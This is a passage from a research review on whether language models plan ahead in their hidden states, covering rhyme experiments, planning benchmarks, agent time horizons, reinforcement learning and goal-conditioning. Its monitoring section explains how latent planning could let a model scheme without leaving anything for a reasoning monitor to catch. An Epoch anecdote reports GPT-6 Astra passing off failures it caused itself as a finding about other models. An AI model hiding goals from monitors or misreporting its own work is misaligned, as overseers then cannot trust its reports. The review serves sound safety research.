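The model seemed to rhyme mostly without a plan for the line. Near the end of the second line, features that respond to an approaching line end became active. They made the model attend back to the end of the first line, copy information about its sound, and pick a word with that sound. The model rhymed more than two words early when the researchers activated these features too soon, and it rarely rhymed when the researchers suppressed them.

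The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Other words in the line also changed, but that does not show that they led up to the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model steered towards a new rhyme wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. They removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there than in the original line. It did equally well with both, so the test gave little evidence of backward planning.

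There were hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in children's stories, the model sometimes added a phrase that suited the word, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts produced the word in a coherent sentence adapted to fit it.

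Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn because preparing for the word "accountant" and preparing for a rhyme require different mechanisms. A model would therefore learn simpler ways to reduce its loss first, and teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan.

### Rhymes in 23 other models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 models, and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism".

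They used a simpler intervention that needs no transcoder. To steer a model from rhymes with "wing" to rhymes with "light", they averaged its hidden states over 85 lines ending in each sound and subtracted the "wing" average from the "light" average. They added 1.5 times this difference to a single hidden state at the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it had ended in the original rhyme without steering. One model had originally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

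To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues showed the model only the second line, with its last word removed. The model then had no rhyme to match, so only the remaining words could favour a particular ending. Every model supplied a last word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Models completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme almost as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original rhyme.

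The two tests measure different things, so this result need not contradict Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which could hide a small contribution from the words themselves. Maar and colleagues removed the steering and the first line, so their test can detect much weaker preparation. It can also count cases that Hanna and Ameisen would not. A model would pass if it wrote most of its line without a plan and then chose "in the" to prepare for "night". It might also pass if steering merely changed the line's topic. Many words that rhyme with "light" concern light and darkness, so the steering may carry some of that meaning along with the sound, and a line about a golden glow is likely to end in "light" whether or not the model planned it.

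Maar and colleagues closely examined the mechanism in only one model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, where the rhyme had its main effect late in the second line. Two attention heads, small units that copy information between positions, accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced word choice only towards the end of the second line. This resembles the late lookup in Qwen-3.

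The studies also appear to disagree about "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering a model's answer from "eye" to "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common in all 23 models, while the smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's tests. The tasks differ enough to explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues used easy questions, put an example of each article in the prompt and measured any shift in how often each article appeared, while Hanna and Ameisen gave one example and counted correct choices. Steering is also less precise here because every question about an eye leads to "an". The average hidden state for those questions may therefore contain "an" as well as "eye", and steering could change the article directly.

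A small experiment with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 offers some evidence on whether a model chooses a verb to fit a number it has yet to write. Researchers asked the model how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. On this prompt, steering the model towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" for the model instead of steering it, it never continued with "1". The steering must therefore have changed the model's representation of the number as well as the verb, although this does not prove that the number determined the verb.

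Maar and colleagues mostly changed the sound a line would end in, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed the exact word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "light" rather than "night", they could shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) and 50 in Gemma 3 (27 billion). The smaller models may represent the sound they need without representing a specific word.

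### A plan, or a memory of the first line

Steering at the last word of the first line has another weakness as evidence of planning. The hidden state there has to represent the word's sound because the word is part of the prompt. Changing that sound is much like editing the prompt, and it would have the same effect on a model that used the first line only when it needed a rhyme. Steering at the newline is more informative because the newline has no sound of its own. If changing the hidden state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position before starting the next line.

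Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models. They took pairs of first lines such as one ending in "doom" and one ending in "dread", and copied hidden states from the second into the first. The table shows how often the model then rhymed with "dread" or its equivalent, for the larger models:

| Model | States copied at the last word | States copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 14 billion | 63% | 7% |
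| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the newline. Around its thirtieth layer, the influence moved from the last word to the newline, and five attention heads caused nearly all of that shift. In the other models, including a Llama model more than twice its size, changing the newline made almost no difference.

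Probes alone would have given a different answer, because they could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model in each of the three families, and they did so better in larger models. But Qwen-3 and Llama 3 did not use this information, so the objection to Dong and colleagues' method also applies to rhyme.

Maar and colleagues had found nearly the same pattern with steering, which worked well at the newline only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. The larger model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme when it was prevented from attending to the newline, as long as it could attend to the last word, so the newline is one of two routes to the rhyme in that model. The difference between Claude and Qwen-3 thus seems to be real, and size alone does not explain it. Ma and Rui do not know what does. Their main experiment used only five pairs of lines,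 and it tested whether the ending changed, not whether the words before it led up to the new ending.

Whether changing a model's rhyme is evidence of planning depends on the token at which the change is made, as an attempt to repeat the rhyme study on very small models shows. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used transcoder features to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. In one four-line poem, the intervention raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%, but only at the last token of the prompt. The graph had a single sharp peak, just like Anthropic's. But the last line already read "And found a hidden passage" and lacked only its final word, so the intervention changed only the next word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition would not count this as planning, because it requires a plan to concern something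 further ahead than the next word. Jacopin first described the result as a replication of Anthropic's planning site, but corrected this in July 2026 after further experiments showed that intervening at the newline had no effect in these models.

### False first steps

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer a different reason why plans look weak. They start from Blondel and colleagues' proof that the best possible next-token predictor takes whole endings into account, and ask why models in use seem to look only a short way ahead. Their answer is that people do not write quite as models do, so a human prompt is slightly unfamiliar to a model. They express this with Bayes' rule:

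P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well a planned answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how common such answers are in general. If the prompt is unfamiliar, many answers seem to fit it about equally well, so the model starts with a common one. As it writes, the context fills with its own familiar text, it becomes more certain of what the prompt requires, and it changes its plan. A hidden state from the beginning would then predict the later text poorly, even though the model had a plan all along.

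Yan and colleagues had two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. They fitted formulas that predicted later guesses from earlier hidden states. The fit was good for the next few tokens and worsened quickly with distance. But when they kept the distance fixed at eight tokens, the fit improved as the list grew, until the formulas accounted for almost 80% of the variation in one model and nearly all of it in the other.

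These figures are weak evidence of planning. They describe how well each formula fits the 69 lists it was built from, and each hidden state contains more than 3,500 numbers, so a good fit is easy to achieve. The models also always output their most probable token, which can lead to repetitive patterns. If that happened here, the later numbers would have been easier to predict for the same reason as those in 0, 2, 4, 6. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the models used the information by changing the hidden states.

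Their second experiment tested whether the false first step appears in the output. A model read 64 numbers drawn at random around some average and then continued the list. When the average was 10, the Llama model's first number was −1.9 on average, and its later numbers moved back towards 10. When it continued a list of its own numbers instead, its first number averaged 9.4. This fits the theory, but the other results are mixed. When the average was −30, the Llama model's first number was further from −30 after its own list than after the random one. For the Qwen model, none of the seven differences between the two kinds of list was statistically significant.

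The theory also seems to conflict with an earlier result. Yan and colleagues expect plans to become steadily more reliable as a model writes, but Dong and colleagues found that their probes were accurate at the start of an answer, less accurate in the middle and accurate again near the end. Those probes predicted a single fact about the answer, such as the animal in a story, rather than the next number in a list, so both patterns could be real. Blondel and colleagues' proof applies only to an ideal predictor, so it cannot settle the matter. Hanna and Ameisen's simpler explanation, that smaller models have not learned to plan for most tasks, fits the evidence from interventions better.

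### What hidden plans mean for monitoring

Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming, or working towards a secret goal. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model with strong latent planning could scheme without writing down anything for a monitor to catch. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion weights, but planning improved with size, so they recommend watching for it as models grow. They also say that reinforcement learning may increase the pressure to plan, since it exposes a model to the consequences of its own choices. Ma and Rui say that developers who test a model by looking only at its outputs may underestimate how much it plans.

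Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to predict when a model will answer wrongly, so that it can be stopped early or prompted to look something up. This would work even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, because the prediction only has to be accurate. But they caution that such probes could expose sensitive information when a model handles private data.

Detecting a hidden goal is harder than detecting a planned rhyme. In a couplet, researchers know that the plan concerns the last word, so they can start from "rabbit" and trace its causes backwards. A model with a hidden goal may never write a word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action instead, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation, and tracing what led to it. This requires transcoders for large models, and few open ones exist. Finding nothing would not be reassuring.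 Lindsey and colleagues knew what kind of plan to look for in Claude's poems, yet they found no plan in half of them and could not tell whether the plans were absent or their tools had missed them.

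## Planning by deployed models, and the part played by reinforcement learning

Researchers have found mostly short and unreliable plans in the hidden states of open models. Yet deployed models solve planning puzzles with solutions hundreds of steps long, and agents built on them complete programming jobs that take a person days. These systems write long chains of thought before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. Finding out which of these taught them to plan takes further experiments.

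### Planning puzzles with familiar and unfamiliar names

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, a collection of planning problems written in English. Each problem gives a starting situation, the permitted actions and a goal, and the model must list actions that lead to the goal. One set, Mystery Blocksworld, is Blocksworld with different names for the objects and relations. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that renaming leaves the rules intact but removes verbal cues, so the set tests whether a model can work from the rules alone.

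PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and the shortest solutions have at most 16 steps. Models of GPT-4's generation could not solve even these reliably, and some early models solved none of the renamed problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test of newer models, with all tools turned off. It used 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and a second version of each problem in which random strings replaced every name. A checking program accepted any valid plan, however long. The table shows how many problems each system solved, including Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

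| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, solved more problems than the competition winner, and removing the names lowered its score only slightly. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have been recalling similar problems from training. But removing the names lost it seven problems in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognition does not seem to account for its score.

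The results also count against the forecast that errors must compound. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. With a 1% chance of error at each step and no corrections, a 1,729-step plan would be correct about once in 35 million attempts. The models must either make errors far less often than that or correct them in their reasoning before writing the final plan.

However, long plans do not always require much look-ahead. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver who moves C aside and puts A on B has achieved half the goal, but now has to take A off again to move B. A solver can avoid this by putting every block on the table and then building the tower from the bottom, which Corrêa and colleagues found Gemini often did. This method uses the goal to choose each block, so it counts as planning,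 but it requires no search through alternatives. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) similarly notes that long plans in some domains just repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can involve goals that interfere with each other.

Tests with renamed actions can mislead in the other direction. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the relations in Blocksworld while keeping every solution the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The extra failures came from badly written actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. These are failures of local consistency, so a low score on renamed problems may reflect trouble applying unfamiliar rules rather than an inability to look ahead. *Testing the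 Planning Claims* renames only objects, to make plans harder to recall. It keeps the original action names for a related reason, arguing that scrambled ones would test symbol manipulation.

### Jobs that take a person a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a test, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long.

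On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. A forum post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, had noted the same pace and linked it to reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

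The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

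METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against assuming the same horizon for other intellectual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

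Even if a model's time horizon were known exactly, it would be a poor measure of planning, because an agent can complete a long task without working out the steps in advance. A week of programming may consist of hundreds of small changes, and after each one the agent can run the program, read the error message and try again.

Models do worse when they cannot easily check their progress. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The article connects this to training, since reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where software can check the answer. But an agent also has more chances to notice its mistakes when a task is checkable, so the pattern alone cannot show that training is responsible.

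In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one clear failure of foresight, GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment with other models and gave them such a small token budget that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failed runs as a finding about the models' abilities.

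Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Again none met its standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The scores cover every kind of shortcoming, including cluttered graphics, so they are only a rough guide to how well the models plan.

### What changes when a model trains on its own text

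Under teacher forcing, a model's predictions never affect the text it reads. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes the whole answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The optimiser tries to maximise

average reward = Σ over all possible answers of p(answer | question) × reward(answer)

It cannot add up all possible answers, so it samples a few and, in the simplest methods, changes the weights in the direction

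(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(answer | question)

The log p here is the same sum over tokens as in the next-token loss. But the model wrote these tokens itself, and the reward determines whether training makes them more or less probable.

At the taxi driver's junction, those differences lead to opposite behaviour. There, 30% of cars turn left, and the chance of reaching the station is 90% after a left turn and 20% after a right. Let q be the probability that a model turns left. Next-token training on the traffic has its lowest loss at q = 0.3, which matches the cars. If the model instead drives the car and gets a reward for reaching the station, its average reward is

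0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

At the start, when the probability q of a left turn is 0.3, the average reward is 0.41. Left turns earn 0.49 more than that on average, and right turns earn 0.21 less, so training makes left turns more common until q reaches 1.

In reinforcement learning, a model that takes a bad early step therefore has to continue from it, and loses the reward it might have earned later. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct token after a wrong prediction, so it can still predict the rest of the text perfectly.

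Some methods, including the widely used PPO algorithm, also train an explicit value function. This is a second network that estimates the eventual reward from each point in the text. Training compares the actual reward with that estimate instead of an overall average. The language model remains a policy, and developers can discard the second network after training because it is only used to guide training.

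None of this guarantees that a model will learn to look ahead in its hidden states. On a path-star graph, a reward for guessing the right first node would give the model no more information than teacher forcing, which supplies the right node, and GPT-2 large could not learn from that. Reinforcement learning could instead help by changing what the model writes before it gives the path. If a few of its sampled answers first traced the arm backwards from the goal, those answers would nearly always receive the reward, and training would make such answers more common.

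That requires the model to produce such an answer at least occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once. What a model can learn from reinforcement learning therefore depends on what it could already do.

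### Whether the base model could already do it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already had. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion, all starting from base models with no instruction training. Both versions of each model got the same prompts and the same number of attempts, k. The score, called pass@k, counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

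The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

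Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, the reasoning in at least one attempt was correct throughout. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of its attempts, while the trained model always solves nine and never solves the tenth. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 90%. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still scores 90%. Most users would still prefer the trained model, because they wouldn't have to pick a correct answer out of 128 attempts.

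That difference is essential for planning. A base model that finds the right path once in 128 attempts, and relies on a program to recognise it, resembles a path-star model whose software tries every arm. In both cases, the model can write the right path but relies on software to select it. Yue and colleagues' result therefore suggests that next-token training can teach a model to produce the steps of a good solution without teaching it to prefer them to worse ones.

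Later work partly supports them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and about 24% of them in a single random attempt, so many were never far beyond its ability. Much of the early gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. But when the researchers continued a run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy scored without regard to format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

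*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* goes further and argues that the right training can extend what a model can do. It concedes that the standard method often fails to do this, because the model gets no signal from problems it never solves. It proposes a curriculum that arranges the training problems so that the model can build up to the hard ones. Frydenlund's varied goals had a similar effect on path-star graphs, where models learned to find a distant goal after training on near ones. Both cases suggest that the choice of training problems can matter as much as the choice of loss.

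Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It beat its base model at every number of attempts, which the models trained with reinforcement learning did not. This kind of training, called distillation, is ordinary next-token prediction on a different kind of text. Published proofs and essays usually leave out the false starts and the search for a solution, whereas DeepSeek-R1's solutions include them. Next-token training can evidently teach a model to reason towards a goal when the text shows how the writer reached it. Human text alone might not have been enough, since DeepSeek-R1 learned to write this way partly through reinforcement learning.

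None of these comparisons holds computation equal. Yue and colleagues matched the number of attempts and capped each at 16,384 tokens, but a model that writes 4,000 tokens per attempt uses four times as much computation as one that writes 1,000. The models trained with reinforcement learning had also had extra training. The comparison most relevant to next-token prediction would train two copies of one base model with the same total computation, one on more next-token prediction and the other with reinforcement learning. Both would then write the same number of tokens per problem, without tools or a checker to choose among their attempts.

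The problems should also require planning, which school mathematics often does not. Corrêa and colleagues' puzzles would work, since GPT-4.1 solved 20 of them and GPT-5 solved 205. They attribute the improvement to GPT-5's training for reasoning, but the two models may differ in many other ways, including size and pre-training data. Running the experiment with and without a written chain of thought would show whether reinforcement learning had improved planning in the hidden states or only in the written reasoning. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* suggests a further check. Its models are trained with feedback from a planning program and then tested on trip planning and calendar scheduling, which were not part of that training, so success there could not come from memorised Blocksworld routines.

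### Training on generated text without rewarding success

Reinforcement learning changes two things at once, because the model trains on its own text and the reward depends on the outcome. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, changed only the first. Their method gives the model the beginning of a real text and has it write several continuations of eight tokens. A frozen copy of the original model converts each continuation, and the real one, into a list of numbers called features. The loss measures how far apart the two sets of features are on average:

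loss = ‖average features of generated text − average features of real text‖²

To reduce this loss, each generated continuation gets a score made of two parts:

score = 2 × similarity to the real continuation − 2 × average similarity to the model's other continuations

The first part favours realistic text, and the second discourages the model from always writing the same thing. No program checks whether the text is correct.

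Applied to the junction, this method would copy the traffic, as next-token training does. Suppose the model turns left with probability q, and two turns have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. A left turn then scores 2 × 0.3 − 2q on average, and a right turn scores 2 × 0.7 − 2(1 − q). The scores are equal at q = 0.3, so training settles there and never favours the turn to the station. The full paper, *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), includes an optional setting that gives more weight to realism. Doubling the first part of the score would move the balance to q = 0.1, which favours the more common turn and makes the car less likely to reach the station.

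Jelassi and colleagues found that, after ordinary next-token fine-tuning on programming examples, the mismatch between the features of generated and real text grew steadily with the length of the continuation. This is direct evidence of the drift that LeCun's argument relies on, but it does not show that the drift makes answers wrong. Energy-based fine-tuning reduced the mismatch at every length they measured, even though it trained on continuations of only eight tokens. Reinforcement learning made the mismatch larger than it was in the original model.

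They then compared accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. With a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion weights, energy-based fine-tuning did better than next-token fine-tuning and at least as well as reinforcement learning that used unit tests to reward correct programs. The model also predicted real text better after energy-based fine-tuning than after next-token fine-tuning, whereas reinforcement learning made its predictions much worse. The benefits held for models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

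On short programs, a model can gain as much from practising on its own text as from a reward for correct answers. This weakens the case that reinforcement learning succeeds only because it rewards outcomes. However, the experiment provides little evidence about long plans. Eight tokens may not finish one line of a program, and the features come from a model already trained on next-token prediction, so they may miss whatever that model failed to learn.

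The method's loss also has the same minimum as the next-token loss, provided the features are detailed enough to tell different texts apart. A model that reached this minimum would still turn left at the junction only 30% of the time, unless its input indicated that the car was going to the station.

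## Giving a language model a goal by conditioning

A model that copies the traffic at the taxi driver's junction turns left 30% of the time, whatever its user wants. If the training records show where each car ended up, the user can change this without a reward or a search. She writes "reached the station" at the top of a new journey and asks the model for the next turn. The model then turns left 66% of the time, the share of left turns among the cars that reached the station. Researchers call this goal-conditioning, which means asking a model for the next step given that a stated outcome will be reached.

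The Decision Transformer (2021), the best-known system of this kind, learns from records of play that include the reward still to come. To use it, someone enters a high reward and takes the actions the model predicts. The robot controller in *RePO-VLA* (2026) learns from successes, recoveries and failures, each labelled with its progress. When the robot is operating, the controller receives the highest label at every step.

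Developers of language models often condition on success indirectly, by sampling many answers, discarding the wrong ones and training the model to imitate the rest. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this trains the model to predict each token given that the answer will turn out right.

A prompt such as "Here is a correct proof" is a looser kind of conditioning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what probably produced the text, though a reply in the discussion explains that a real model need not literally make this inference. That phrase is also weak evidence that the proof is correct, because people write it above faulty proofs too, and an ideal predictor would reproduce those errors.

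### How conditioning brings in a value function

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a step when the outcome is known:

p(step | text so far, success) = p(step | text so far) × p(success | text so far and step) / p(success | text so far)

For a left turn, this is 0.30 × 0.90 / 0.41, or 0.66. The 0.90 is the value of turning left, and the 0.41 is the share of all cars that reach the station. The 0.41 is the same for both turns, so it only makes their probabilities add up to 1.

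A model that gets these probabilities right therefore behaves as if it had multiplied its ordinary policy by a value function. Like the soft Bellman result for ideal predictors, this describes the correct output but not how a network computes it. A network that cannot estimate the values will fall back on the ordinary probabilities. This happened on path-star graphs, where every prompt included the goal but the models still chose among the arms at random.

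The value in the formula also depends on who takes the later steps. It is the chance of success if the rest of the journey goes like those in the training data. In the first taxi example, the car makes whatever turn the passenger predicts. A goal-conditioned model is like that passenger if she knows the car will reach the station but assumes, at every junction, that an average driver, rather than her own predictions, will steer it from then on.

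### A strong first move that people rarely finish

Suppose people open a game with move A half the time and move B the other half. After A, a player wins only by making one particular follow-up, which people find 10% of the time. After B, a player wins 30% of the time whatever she does next, because the rest depends on the dice.

People win 20% of these games overall. A quarter of the wins begin with A, since 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.25. A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with A only 25% of the time. But everyone who won after A made the right follow-up, so the model always makes it too. It wins every game it opens with A and 30% of the others, which gives

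0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475

If it always opened with A, it would win every game. It avoids its best move because people usually waste it.

A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because 25% is the correct prediction. Training the model on games it has played and won does help. In its own games, A always leads to a win, so A makes up a larger share of the wins after each round of training.

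| Model | Opens with A | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 50% | 20% |
| Conditioned on winning | 25% | 47.5% |
| Retrained once on its own wins | 53% | 67% |
| Retrained twice | 79% | 85% |
| Retrained three times | 93% | 95% |

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) named this problem predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. They attribute it to the model mistaking who is playing. A model trained on many players learns to infer a player's skill from her moves. If strong and weak players both open with A, but weak players are far more common, a player who opens with A is probably weak. After A, the model therefore expects a weak player's next move, even though it will choose that move itself.

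They used noughts and crosses to test the effect of retraining. A small transformer with 2.7 million weights learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played against an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When it went first, the model averaged 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on victory. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this further, to 0.83. Its score when it went second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had gone first in all the new training games.

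These scores fit the theory but do not isolate the cause. The unconditioned model also improved when it went first, from 0.57 to 0.77 over two rounds of the same training, so some of the gain may have come from additional training.

### Defining and removing incoherence

Conditioning picks out actions that lead to success if the later choices follow the training data, but anyone who uses the model to act needs actions that lead to success when the model itself makes those choices. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) draw this distinction in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*.

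To measure the gap, they first calculate each action's chance of success when the model continues by itself. They then convert these chances into recommended probabilities:

recommended probability ∝ (chance of success)^(1/δ)

The number δ sets how strictly the recommendation favours the best action. The incoherence is the KL divergence of the model's actual probabilities from the recommended ones, averaged over the situations the model reaches and summed over the steps.

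In the game, the conditioned model wins with probability 1 after A and 0.3 after B. With δ = 1, it should therefore open with A 77% of the time (1/1.3). But it does so 25% of the time, and the incoherence of this first choice is 0.60.

A coherent model isn't necessarily the best one. A model that opened with A 77% of the time would be perfectly coherent at δ = 1, but it would win only 84% of its games. With retraining, the incoherence of the first move, measured at δ = 1, falls to 0.14 after one round and to 0.001 after two, then rises again as the model starts opening with A more than 77% of the time. Karwowski and Douglas prove that incoherence disappears in the limit where retraining continues indefinitely and δ shrinks to zero.

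They also prove that a round of conditioning and retraining never lowers the average chance of success. In the game, for example, choosing the first move by the conditioned probabilities would raise the winning rate from 20% to 25% even if people made all the follow-ups, because the model shifts towards the move that works more often for people. The model's follow-ups, which are better than people's, then raise the rate to 47.5%. If the original data give every action some probability in every situation, repeated retraining approaches the best possible policy. An action that never appears in the data keeps a probability of zero however often the model retrains.

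Another theorem describes retraining when each action always leads to the same next situation. In that case, k rounds of conditioning, counting the first, give the same result as conditioning the original data once on a stricter outcome, in which every chance of success is raised to the power k. In the game, this amounts to asking how people opened when the same moves would have won k times in a row. A with the right follow-up is certain to win three times in a row, while B has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of doing so. After three rounds, the probability of A is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.027), or 79%, as in the table.

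A developer can therefore get the improvement either by training the model for more rounds or by sampling many answers each time someone uses it and keeping the best. The two methods are no longer equivalent when actions have random effects on what happens next, although retraining still helps in that case.

### When one round of conditioning is enough

The game may make conditioning look worse than it is for ordinary text. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. If the finished text alone determines success, as it does for a proof that a program can check, an ideal conditioned model always succeeds. It never writes a token that makes success impossible, so it must end with a valid proof. Karwowski and Douglas prove more generally that, under these conditions, choosing each step by its conditioned probability is equivalent to drawing a whole text at random from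 the successful ones.

Such a model would still prefer proof methods that people often complete, but it would complete whichever one it chose. Incoherence makes the model fail more often only when the outcome also depends on something outside the text, such as dice, an opponent or a reader's reaction. Incoherence can also matter when some successes are better than others, because a short proof that few people can finish will be rarer among the successful texts than a long one that most people can finish.

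Conditioning does not make a hard prediction easy for a real model. A heading such as "Correct prime factors" doesn't help a model factor a large number. Conditioning also makes a model too ambitious if the people who wrote its training data were more capable than it is. If experts always find the follow-up to A, then A has a value of 1 in their records, and a weaker model trained on those records will open with A and then fail. If the writers were less capable than the model, conditioning makes it too cautious.

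### The link to reinforcement learning

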